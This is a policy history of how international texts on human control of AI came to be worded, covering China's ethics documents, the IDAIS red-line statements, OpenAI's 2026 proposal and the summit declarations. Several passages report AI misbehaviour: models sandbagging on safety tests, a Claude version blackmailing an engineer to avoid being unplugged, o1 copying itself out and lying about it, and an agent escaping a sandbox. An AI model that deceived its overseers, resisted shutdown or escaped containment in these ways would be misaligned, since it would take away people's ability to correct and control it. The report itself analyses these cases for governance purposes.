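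Zhang cited China's military and ethics papers as two parts of one contribution to UN discussions. His fifth principle, on peaceful use, called for responsible defence policies and warned against the misuse of AI weapons, but it did not mention human control. Three months later, the Initiative treated weapons and human control separately. It asked developers to keep AI under human control, asked armies to be prudent, and mentioned neither autonomous killing nor a stop button.

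The wordings compare as follows, in order of date.

| Date | Text | Wording | What people should control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2019 | Governance principles | 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), with no mention of human control | AI systems |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethics code | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | AI |
| 13 December 2021 | Li Song's presentation of the weapons paper | 确保人工智能武器永远处于人类控制之下 | AI weapons |
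| November 2022 | Ethics paper | "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans" | AI |
| 18 July 2023 | Zhang's speech | "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" | Risks |
| 18 October 2023 | The Initiative | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | AI |

### "Secure and controllable"

The phrase 安全可控 is older than all of these texts, and it first concerned ordinary computers and software. 安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure", which is why DigiChina prints both. Xi used the phrase in a 2016 speech about internet technologies that matter for national and economic security. *Beijing Wants to Rewrite the Rules of the Internet*, an article reposted by Vietnam Human Rights Defenders, says the phrase means that the government has broad discretion over how to protect networks, devices and data, even without written rules. The article links the policy to real worries about cyberattacks and stolen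 data, and to a wish to replace foreign components with Chinese ones.

Cato Institute's *Cybersecurity or Protectionism* describes Chinese laws that in effect required imported technology to be "secure and controllable", and reports that American companies expected these laws to cause delays and supply chain problems. In 2018 China also published national standards for rating how secure and controllable products are. One of them, *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第5部分*, covers general-purpose computers, and another part of the series covers office software.

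In this older sense, the threat to control is another person or country, rather than software that resists being shut down. A foreign operating system that does everything its users ask might still count as uncontrollable, because its maker could withhold updates. By the same standard, a Chinese AI model might count as controllable even though its own engineers cannot predict what it will do.

This ambiguity carries over into the Initiative's introduction, which calls for AI to be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese word 可控 means only that something can be controlled, without specifying by whom. The control clause is clearer because it specifies humans, but control by a government alone would still satisfy it, because government officials are human.

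The 2021 code connects the old phrase to the new clause. "Controllability" is in the paragraph's heading, and the clause about human control helps explain it. The industry alliance had already explained the word in 2019 as the ability of humans to take over. So by the time the phrase reached the ethics code, Chinese writers on AI had given it a second meaning close to what safety researchers mean by control. The older meaning remained in use elsewhere.

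### Three possible sources

China published the control clause in the ethics code eleven weeks before the December 2021 weapons paper, so the clause cannot have come from that paper.

The wording could still have come from weapons diplomacy in general, since the ethics code could have taken both human control and the right to suspend a system from the earlier CCW discussions, including China's own 2018 definition. Publication dates are also weak evidence of when the texts were written. The committee did research, drafted the code and collected opinions before September 2021, and the foreign ministry may have been working on the weapons paper during the same months.

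The words "human control" are poor evidence of where the Initiative's wording came from. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, uses the same Chinese term, 人类控制, in its account of the weapons talks. It says that the United States first preferred "human judgement" and gradually came to accept "human control" as campaigners and some developing countries pressed for a ban. Anyone writing in Chinese about weapons or AI ethics would probably have chosen this term, whether or not they had read the literature on the other subject.

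Longer matches in wording are better evidence of origin, and those for the control clause suggest that it came from China's domestic AI ethics documents. The 2021 code contains the whole clause, the 2019 principles contain the four adjectives after it, and the 2022 ethics paper, which closely follows the code, contains the duty on "R&D entities".

Weapons diplomacy influenced other parts of the Initiative. Besides the sentence on military AI, the Initiative shares with the December 2021 paper the call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and the objection to "drawing ideological lines". But the drafters probably did not take the control clause from that paper, because they placed it away from the sentence on military AI and left out the demand that people can suspend the system.

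The phrase "secure and controllable" explains why Chinese AI policy addressed control, since the 2019 principles discussed the subject under that heading. It doesn't explain why the code mentions humans and a right to suspend. Research on AI risk could have contributed to that wording. Zeng Yi, who spoke at the Security Council in 2023, was the lead drafter of *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, 2019). Published in May 2019, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* encouraged research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but its passage on long-term planning calls for AI that will always be beneficial and does not mention control.

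The clause most likely began in domestic AI ethics, as an explanation of what "controllable" means, and Chinese diplomats then probably carried it into the Initiative through the 2022 paper. China had submitted that paper to the CCW, so it is not surprising that the clause resembles weapons language. It is still unclear where the idea in the 2021 code came from, and only drafts of the code or accounts from people who worked on it could settle that.

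## Scientists' statements and public calls for red lines, 2023 to 2026

On 18 October 2023, the day Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists began a three-day meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They published a joint statement on 31 October, so they could have read the Initiative first. The statement's Chinese version uses the Initiative's term for human control, 人类控制, but not its sixteen-character clause. The term is too common to show that the scientists borrowed it from the Initiative.

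The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). China had only asked developers to "ensure" human control. The scientists went further by listing things that no AI system should do or be able to do, which they call red lines, and asking governments to enforce them.

### Who convenes the dialogues and who signs

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the Ditchley meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit led by Fynn Heide, now organises the dialogues. Bengio, Yao and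 Russell signed all five statements up to June 2026.

Most of the other signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* are academics, but some are company staff or former politicians. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice. A few signatories work for public bodies, but no government has signed, so the statements are not binding.

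The organisers also hope to reach governments through track II diplomacy, in which experts from rival countries talk unofficially and take the results to their officials. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research about such diplomacy to advise people who run meetings on AI safety. The scientists presented their Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. In Beijing the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR AI. This is weak evidence of influence, because FAR AI was a partner in the first dialogue and did not identify the officials.

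### Ditchley Park: terminating every copy

The Ditchley signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They wanted governments to define red lines and to order the immediate termination of any AI system that crossed one, "including all copies". Governments would cooperate to build and maintain the capacity to do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Governments would also register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies.

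This addresses the gap in China's Initiative on developers who cannot keep a model under control, and partly addresses the gap on open-source copies. Registration would let a government know who lawfully holds a copy of a model, but it would not help the government find copies that people have hidden or that a model has made of itself.

The signatories directly demanded control in one sentence: "Sufficient human control needs to be ensured for these systems." The English version does not specify who should ensure it, while the Chinese version reads "we must ensure". On regulation, the English version states that developers should satisfy regulators that a system is safe, but in the Chinese version they must prove it to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licence.

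"Sufficient" needs a definition, as "meaningful" does in the weapons debate. The scientists did not say how much control would be enough, and they gave no example of a red line.

### Beijing: five red lines

They gave examples at their second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, and the signatories said more could be added.

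1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This applies to exact copies and also to new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
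4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

The first, fourth and fifth lines prohibit abilities. A model that could copy itself to other servers has crossed the first line even if it has never tried to, and regulators would have to test for that ability. The second line prohibits conduct, so a regulator can apply it only after observing what a system does, and must then decide what counts as "unduly".

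The first red line required a person to approve each act of copying or improvement, because after enough unapproved copies nobody could shut the system down. The scientists used control over this decision to protect control over the system. Article 36 had done the reverse when it treated the ability to stop a weapon as a support for control over the decision to attack.

Human control would not prevent what the third line prohibits, because a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be doing exactly what a human told it to do. The fourth line does not cover attacks that a person directs step by step. None of the five lines prohibits a missile from using AI to pick its own targets.

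The signatories proposed enforcing the lines by having countries register large models and training runs, and by making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

### Venice: three proposals

The third meeting, in September 2024, dealt mostly with how to make such rules work. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) stated that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, and it made three proposals.

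Under the first, emergency preparedness, national AI safety authorities would meet in an international body. They would register models, report incidents to each other, write contingency plans for a catastrophe and agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response. The body could later set standards and make market access depend on meeting them.

The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, sorts models by capability. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below an "early-warning threshold", the capability level at which a model may come close to a red line. Above it, they would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and states could require approval from independent experts before any further training or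 release. Monitoring would continue after release. The signatories suggested automatic checks that safely shut a model down if somebody runs it in a setting that its safety case did not cover. Software would then stop the model, and people would control it only through the conditions they had set beforehand, much as the operators in the British minister's example controlled an automatic weapon by setting its parameters.

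The third proposal was for independent research into verification, meaning ways for states to check claims made by developers and, eventually, by other states. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. To keep the research independent, they wanted scientists around the world to carry it out and many governments and philanthropists to fund it.

### Shanghai: why deception came first

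By the fourth meeting, in July 2025, the scientists' main concern was AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The Chinese title of their statement translates as "Ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human wellbeing". They wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that earlier IDAIS statements had placed most of the risk in the future.

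Deception was the last of the five Beijing red lines, and the scientists defined it in terms of the other four. It became more important because the Beijing and Venice proposals depend on testing. For example, a model might recognise a test of whether it can copy itself to another server, and fail on purpose. The developer would then record the model as safe, submit a safety case and release it, and every audit that relied on the test would also be wrong.

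*Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) makes this argument in general terms and describes three points at which a model may deceive its developers. During training, it may comply selectively so that they do not change its preferences. During evaluation, it may behave better than it otherwise would. Once in use, it may evade the controls on it. If it succeeds at any of these, its developers are less able to find and fix any other danger.

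The scientists could also cite recent cases. AFP's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), published a month before the meeting, described a version of Anthropic's Claude that blackmailed an engineer when threatened with being unplugged. It also reported that OpenAI's o1 model tried to download itself onto external servers and denied it when caught. Researchers had set up situations like these to provoke misbehaviour. The cases are good evidence of what the models could do, but much weaker evidence of how often models would do it in ordinary use.

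In Shanghai the scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, "global verifiable red lines" backed by an international body, and research into systems that are safe by design.

At their fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists shifted their priority to misuse by people, but did not withdraw the claim they had made in Shanghai. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected non-state groups with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought biological misuse was not far behind. They listed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead, and said the spread of cyberattacks should serve as a warning of these.

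### The Singapore Consensus

Many of the same scientists have also worked on a research agenda. In April 2025, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for keeping general-purpose AI under control, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), dated 8 May. Unlike the IDAIS statements, it has contributors rather than signatories. It proposes no red lines. Euronews (2025) summarised its three areas as assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. The Singapore Consensus thus treats control as an unsolved technical problem, whereas China's Initiative had treated it as something developers could be told to ensure.

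A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed in July 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. Its lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and its steering committee includes all four founders of IDAIS. The lead writers described it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It reports that behaviour that undermines control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

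Casper and Mindermann also raised a difficulty that the IDAIS proposals had not covered. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside the company, including for safety tests, so human staff may struggle to understand and check that oversight. A company could then truthfully report that it monitors every model, even though no person could confirm what the monitors had found. A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, lists "interruptibility" and "human oversight" as separate principles, which matches the difference between being able to stop a system and being able to supervise it.

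### Two public calls in 2025

Two campaigns brought the subject to a wider public in autumn 2025. The first, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began in September during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". As of early December 2026, no such agreement existed.

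The call warns that many experts believe "it will become increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years", but it does not explicitly demand such control. Article 36 had used the phrase "meaningful human control" for individual attacks, and the call applies it to AI in general.

*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the campaign's own site, lists more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed. So did employees of companies that would be subject to the rules, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

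The organisers gave examples of red lines in a list of frequently asked questions, but did not ask signatories to endorse any particular one. Some examples limit how people use AI, and others limit how AI behaves. The restricted uses include giving AI nuclear launch authority and using weapons that kill "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The restricted behaviours include self-replication without human authorisation. These two groups roughly match the distinction between human control over a decision and human control over a system.

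One of the behavioural limits, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately terminate "if meaningful human control over them is lost". The organisers took it from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society text that obliges institutions to terminate an AI system once human control of it is no longer possible. They added the word "meaningful", with much the same effect as when Article 36 added it in the weapons debate. An operator who can still press a button but no longer understands the system might claim to have control under the original wording. With the added word, somebody has to decide whether that control is meaningful.

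The second, stricter campaign began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

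Most of the red lines would let developers build a system but require them to prove that it lacks certain abilities. The Statement on Superintelligence would stop them from building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. It therefore states the conclusion that China's Initiative left out, that developers should not build a system if they cannot ensure control of it.

### Which weapons the scientists had in mind

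The first three IDAIS statements do not mention autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The only weapons they mention are weapons of mass destruction, which AI might help people make.

In Beijing, the scientists compared their effort to the Cold War, when scientists and governments had helped to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) appeared in Noema, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host the Venice meeting. It likened the dialogues to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met unofficially, and the dialogues follow much the same format.

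Verification also has a nuclear precedent. The Venice signatories wrote that trusted verification methods had previously allowed states to reach agreements despite tension between them, and suggested that states might one day check each other's declarations of large training runs. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua, argued that the Cold War powers reached agreements before they trusted each other because they could use seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections.

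But much of what the scientists proposed has other origins. The Venice signatories borrowed the safety case, which is common in engineering fields that endanger lives, and compared the duties of AI engineers to those of doctors and lawyers. Registration, audits and conditions on market access are ordinary product regulation. When the Global Call began, Russell compared AI companies to builders of nuclear power stations, a precedent from nuclear safety rather than arms control. The campaign's organisers also cited treaties on chemical weapons, landmines, the ozone layer and the high seas, and suggested a technical body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

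Nuclear arms control therefore explains these texts better than the debate on autonomous weapons does, but only in part. It supplied the example of rivals cooperating and the idea that they can check on each other. The rules for developers draw more on engineering and product safety. The statements also lack the best-known feature of nuclear arms control, a numerical limit on what each side may have.

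Some of the signatories had nonetheless spent years on autonomous weapons:

- Stuart Russell spoke to the CCW's expert meeting in 2015. In 2017 he helped the Future of Life Institute to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, which campaigners showed at the CCW talks in Geneva.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the institute. Its 2015 open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". He signed the Ditchley and Shanghai statements.
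- Yi Zeng, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that humans must control all weapons that use AI. In the same speech he warned of human extinction.
- Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She had earlier led talks between Chinese and American experts on military AI.

The two debates had so many people in common that ideas could easily have passed between them, but the overlap does not prove that they did. If Russell had brought the vocabulary of the weapons talks into IDAIS, it should appear in the statements he signed, and it is absent from the first three. His 2019 book shows that he also had reasons unrelated to weapons to worry about uncontrollable machines. The institute's open letter brought AI researchers into a debate among diplomats and campaigners, which suggests that some ideas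 moved the other way.

The Global Call is the most likely case of real borrowing. Its organisers list autonomous weapons among their examples and use "meaningful human control" both for them and for AI systems in general, so they clearly know the phrase's history. But they have expanded the list since the campaign began, so it is weaker evidence of what the original drafters were thinking. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the related meetings, lists loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons as separate areas in which governments might draw red lines.

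### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

OpenAI later proposed something closer to a limit on AI capability. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would prefer never to build superintelligence if building it "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and that they thought every leading developer should make the same commitment.

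*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two proposed principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

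Altman and Brockman favoured measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had suggested the week before. But they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two companies could compare perplexity scores, but the scores do not show whether anyone can understand or stop the models. A limit expressed in perplexity would protect human control only if researchers first established the score at which monitoring starts to fail.

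OpenAI also gave a reason for limits that does not depend on AI being misaligned. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The Ditchley signatories had made a similar point in 2023 when they warned that aligned systems could disempower existing institutions. On this view, people could lose control without any system disobeying them, because they would no longer be able to judge the advice they were following. Altman and Brockman want people to control "the future", which is broader than a decision or an AI system. This is closer to the broad sense of control that Chin and colleagues use.

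They argued that the rules must be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed environment for running software), and it described the competitive disadvantage as real. The pause shows that a company can stop temporarily on its own, but not that it would stop permanently.

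Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, because a limit that can always be raised is hard to distinguish from a schedule. The second has more substance because it would make a developer prove that going further is safe before doing so, much like the safety case proposed in Venice. But as Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid superintelligence until two conditions are met, whereas OpenAI would continue development, stopping at each threshold to show that it is safe to pass.

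On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei was worried about models that build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement, which the first Beijing red line covers. The waiting period gives people time to examine a model before using it to improve others, but unlike the Beijing wording, it does not require anyone to approve each improvement.

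### Are the red lines too vague to enforce?

Futurism complained that the Venice signatories were vague about what the risks are. A reader could make the same complaint about the wording of the Beijing lines. A regulator would have to decide what "unduly" means for an AI system that gains influence because millions of people choose to use it, and how much help with a weapon is "substantial".

The scientists reply that the lines are a starting point, and that researchers should turn them into tests before any model comes close to crossing them. Some have done so. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. According to Concordia AI, a companion report applied the framework to 18 models. Global Call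 campaigners point to similar thresholds in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

This answers the objection fairly well for cyberattacks and weapons, where testers can set a task and see whether the model completes it. The answer is weaker for power seeking, which is not among the Shanghai laboratory's seven dangers, and for deception, where a capable model may recognise the test. There is also no agreed list of red lines, and those in The Future Society's report had "notable support" at the meeting but not full consensus. "Meaningful human control" entered diplomacy despite its vague wording, but governments at the CCW have argued for more than a decade about what it requires. By contrast, the red lines campaigners had hoped for an enforceable agreement within about fifteen months.

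### Is the danger speculative?

Other critics think loss of control is too speculative to justify international rules. In November 2023, when governments first met to discuss frontier AI, some of these critics, including Lewis Liu, the head of a machine-learning company, argued that such fears were exaggerated. At that time the Ditchley signatories could offer little in reply except reasoning about systems that did not exist.

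Campaigners for the Global Call now answer that risks once seen as speculative are already emerging, and cite experiments in which models deceived their developers or resisted control. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, though researchers often designed them to bring it out. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox in September 2026 is harder to dismiss, because it happened during the company's own work on its most capable models and led it to pause that work. The event probably falls short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because OpenAI was still able to pause.

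The step from an escape that people can contain to one that they cannot remains speculative. The Beijing signatories thought catastrophe possible "within our lifetimes", and no experiment can confirm that in advance. Their case for acting early is that a red line on self-replication is useful only while people can still find and shut down the copies. This argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, but it is weaker for the most drastic measures. A government that doubted the danger could still reasonably require developers to register large models, report incidents and test for self-replication, since these measures would do little harm if the fears proved wrong. It would need much more confidence in the danger to support a prohibition on superintelligence.

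## AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The day after the Ditchley Park scientists published their statement, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first of four international AI summits. The others took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one declaration, none of them legally binding.

| Declaration | Endorsed by | Words on control or oversight of AI | Main undertaking |
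|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; "appropriate human oversight" | Study the risks together and build national policies based on them |
| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | Support AI safety institutes and joint safety research |
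| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; "meaningful human oversight" | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Widen access to AI and cooperate on its effects on work and energy |
| New Delhi, 19 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund | None | "Take note" of voluntary initiatives |

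### Bletchley Park: "unintended issues of control"

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), countries including the United States and China named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk from frontier AI.

Alignment concerns whether a system does what people intend. Suppose a company trains a model to resolve customer complaints, and the model learns to mark complaints as resolved without dealing with them. The model is doing something its makers did not want, although nobody has misused it. If it also hides this from them or evades their attempts to correct it, they have a problem of control as well. Misuse occurs when a system does what somebody wants and that person wants to cause harm. The countries attribute both risks partly to capabilities that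 people do not fully understand and therefore cannot easily predict. Norbert Wiener had the same worry about the checkers program.

The countries tied control to alignment, which left out some cases. People could lose control of a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood what it was doing, as OpenAI's leaders argued in 2026. People can also keep control of a misaligned system if they notice the fault and can switch the system off.

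The phrase describes a risk and sets no requirement. Two weeks earlier, China had called on developers to "ensure" that AI always remains under human control, but the declaration it signed at Bletchley gives nobody that duty. The countries wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The countries themselves resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act". Human oversight appears only in a list of subjects that need attention.

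The whole phrase most likely comes from AI research, as the term "alignment" does. Nothing in the declaration suggests a source in weapons diplomacy. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and did not mention autonomous weapons or the use of force.

### Seoul: models that evade oversight

Six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint goals in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The declaration did not mention control or oversight. Their ministers met the next day with colleagues from 17 more countries and were much more specific. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on the ministers' list.

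The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) recognises that a model could pose severe risks through its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might evade oversight by circumventing safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

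Deception and replication without explicit approval were also among the red lines that scientists had proposed in Beijing ten weeks earlier. The ministers may have drawn on that list, or both groups may have used the same research. The scientists wanted to prohibit both, but the ministers only recognised that they could be dangerous.

As a remedy, the ministers proposed working with developers on safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". They did not explain what would make oversight meaningful. The similarity to "meaningful human control", the phrase from the weapons talks, is weak evidence of borrowing, because the ministers also promised "meaningful steps" to unlock the benefits of AI and worried that models might "meaningfully assist" non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons. The arms agreements they cited were the chemical and biological weapons conventions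 and Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups; they did not cite the CCW.

Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who had addressed the Security Council in 2023, used language closer to that of the weapons debate. In a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024), he called for risk thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control" of frontier AI. Article 36 had offered "effective" and "sufficient" as alternatives to "meaningful" years before. But Zeng was commenting on companies' promises, and no government adopted the wording.

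The ministers' most concrete undertaking was to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without protective measures. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government) describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds of this kind.

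### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own commitments on 21 May. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments (2024).

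The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets out a procedure:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain how protective measures will keep the risks below the thresholds.
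4. Continue developing and deploying the model only if the remaining risks would stay below them. In the extreme case, do "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to explain whether and how outsiders help check that the company follows it.

The fourth step addresses what developers should do if they cannot make a model safe enough, a question that China's Initiative had left open. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments contribute "as appropriate", and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said in the British press release that regulation would have to accompany it.

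The companies did not mention human control or human oversight. A company might well set a threshold for self-replication, but it would also comply with the text if it set thresholds only for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The procedure resembles risk management in other dangerous industries and does not recognisably draw on the debate on autonomous weapons.

### Paris: human control only for weapons

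The Paris summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They also commended the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments from those summits. The statement does not mention human control or oversight, and it does not set the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then.

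In Paris, some governments discussed human control in a separate text about weapons. According to the EU Delegation in Vienna (2025), 27 countries endorsed the "Paris Declaration on maintaining human control in AI enabled weapon systems", which recalls their commitments under international humanitarian law. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, mentions both this text and the main summit declaration. The weapons declaration comes from weapons diplomacy. Ministers in Seoul had written about human oversight of general-purpose models nine months earlier, but in Paris only the military text addressed human control.

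The United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement. They also did not join two others, on labour and on military AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Their reasons were apparently opposite, according to the Law Gazette. The American government gave no official reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

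Britain complained that the statement lacked substance. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that it gave too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing on safe AI.

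The letter does not support the conclusion that Britain stayed out because the wording on control had gone. Twycross never mentioned human control, and "national security" could just as well refer to terrorists or hostile states using AI.

### New Delhi: no mention of risk

The New Delhi declaration has far more endorsements than any of the others. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when it came out. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

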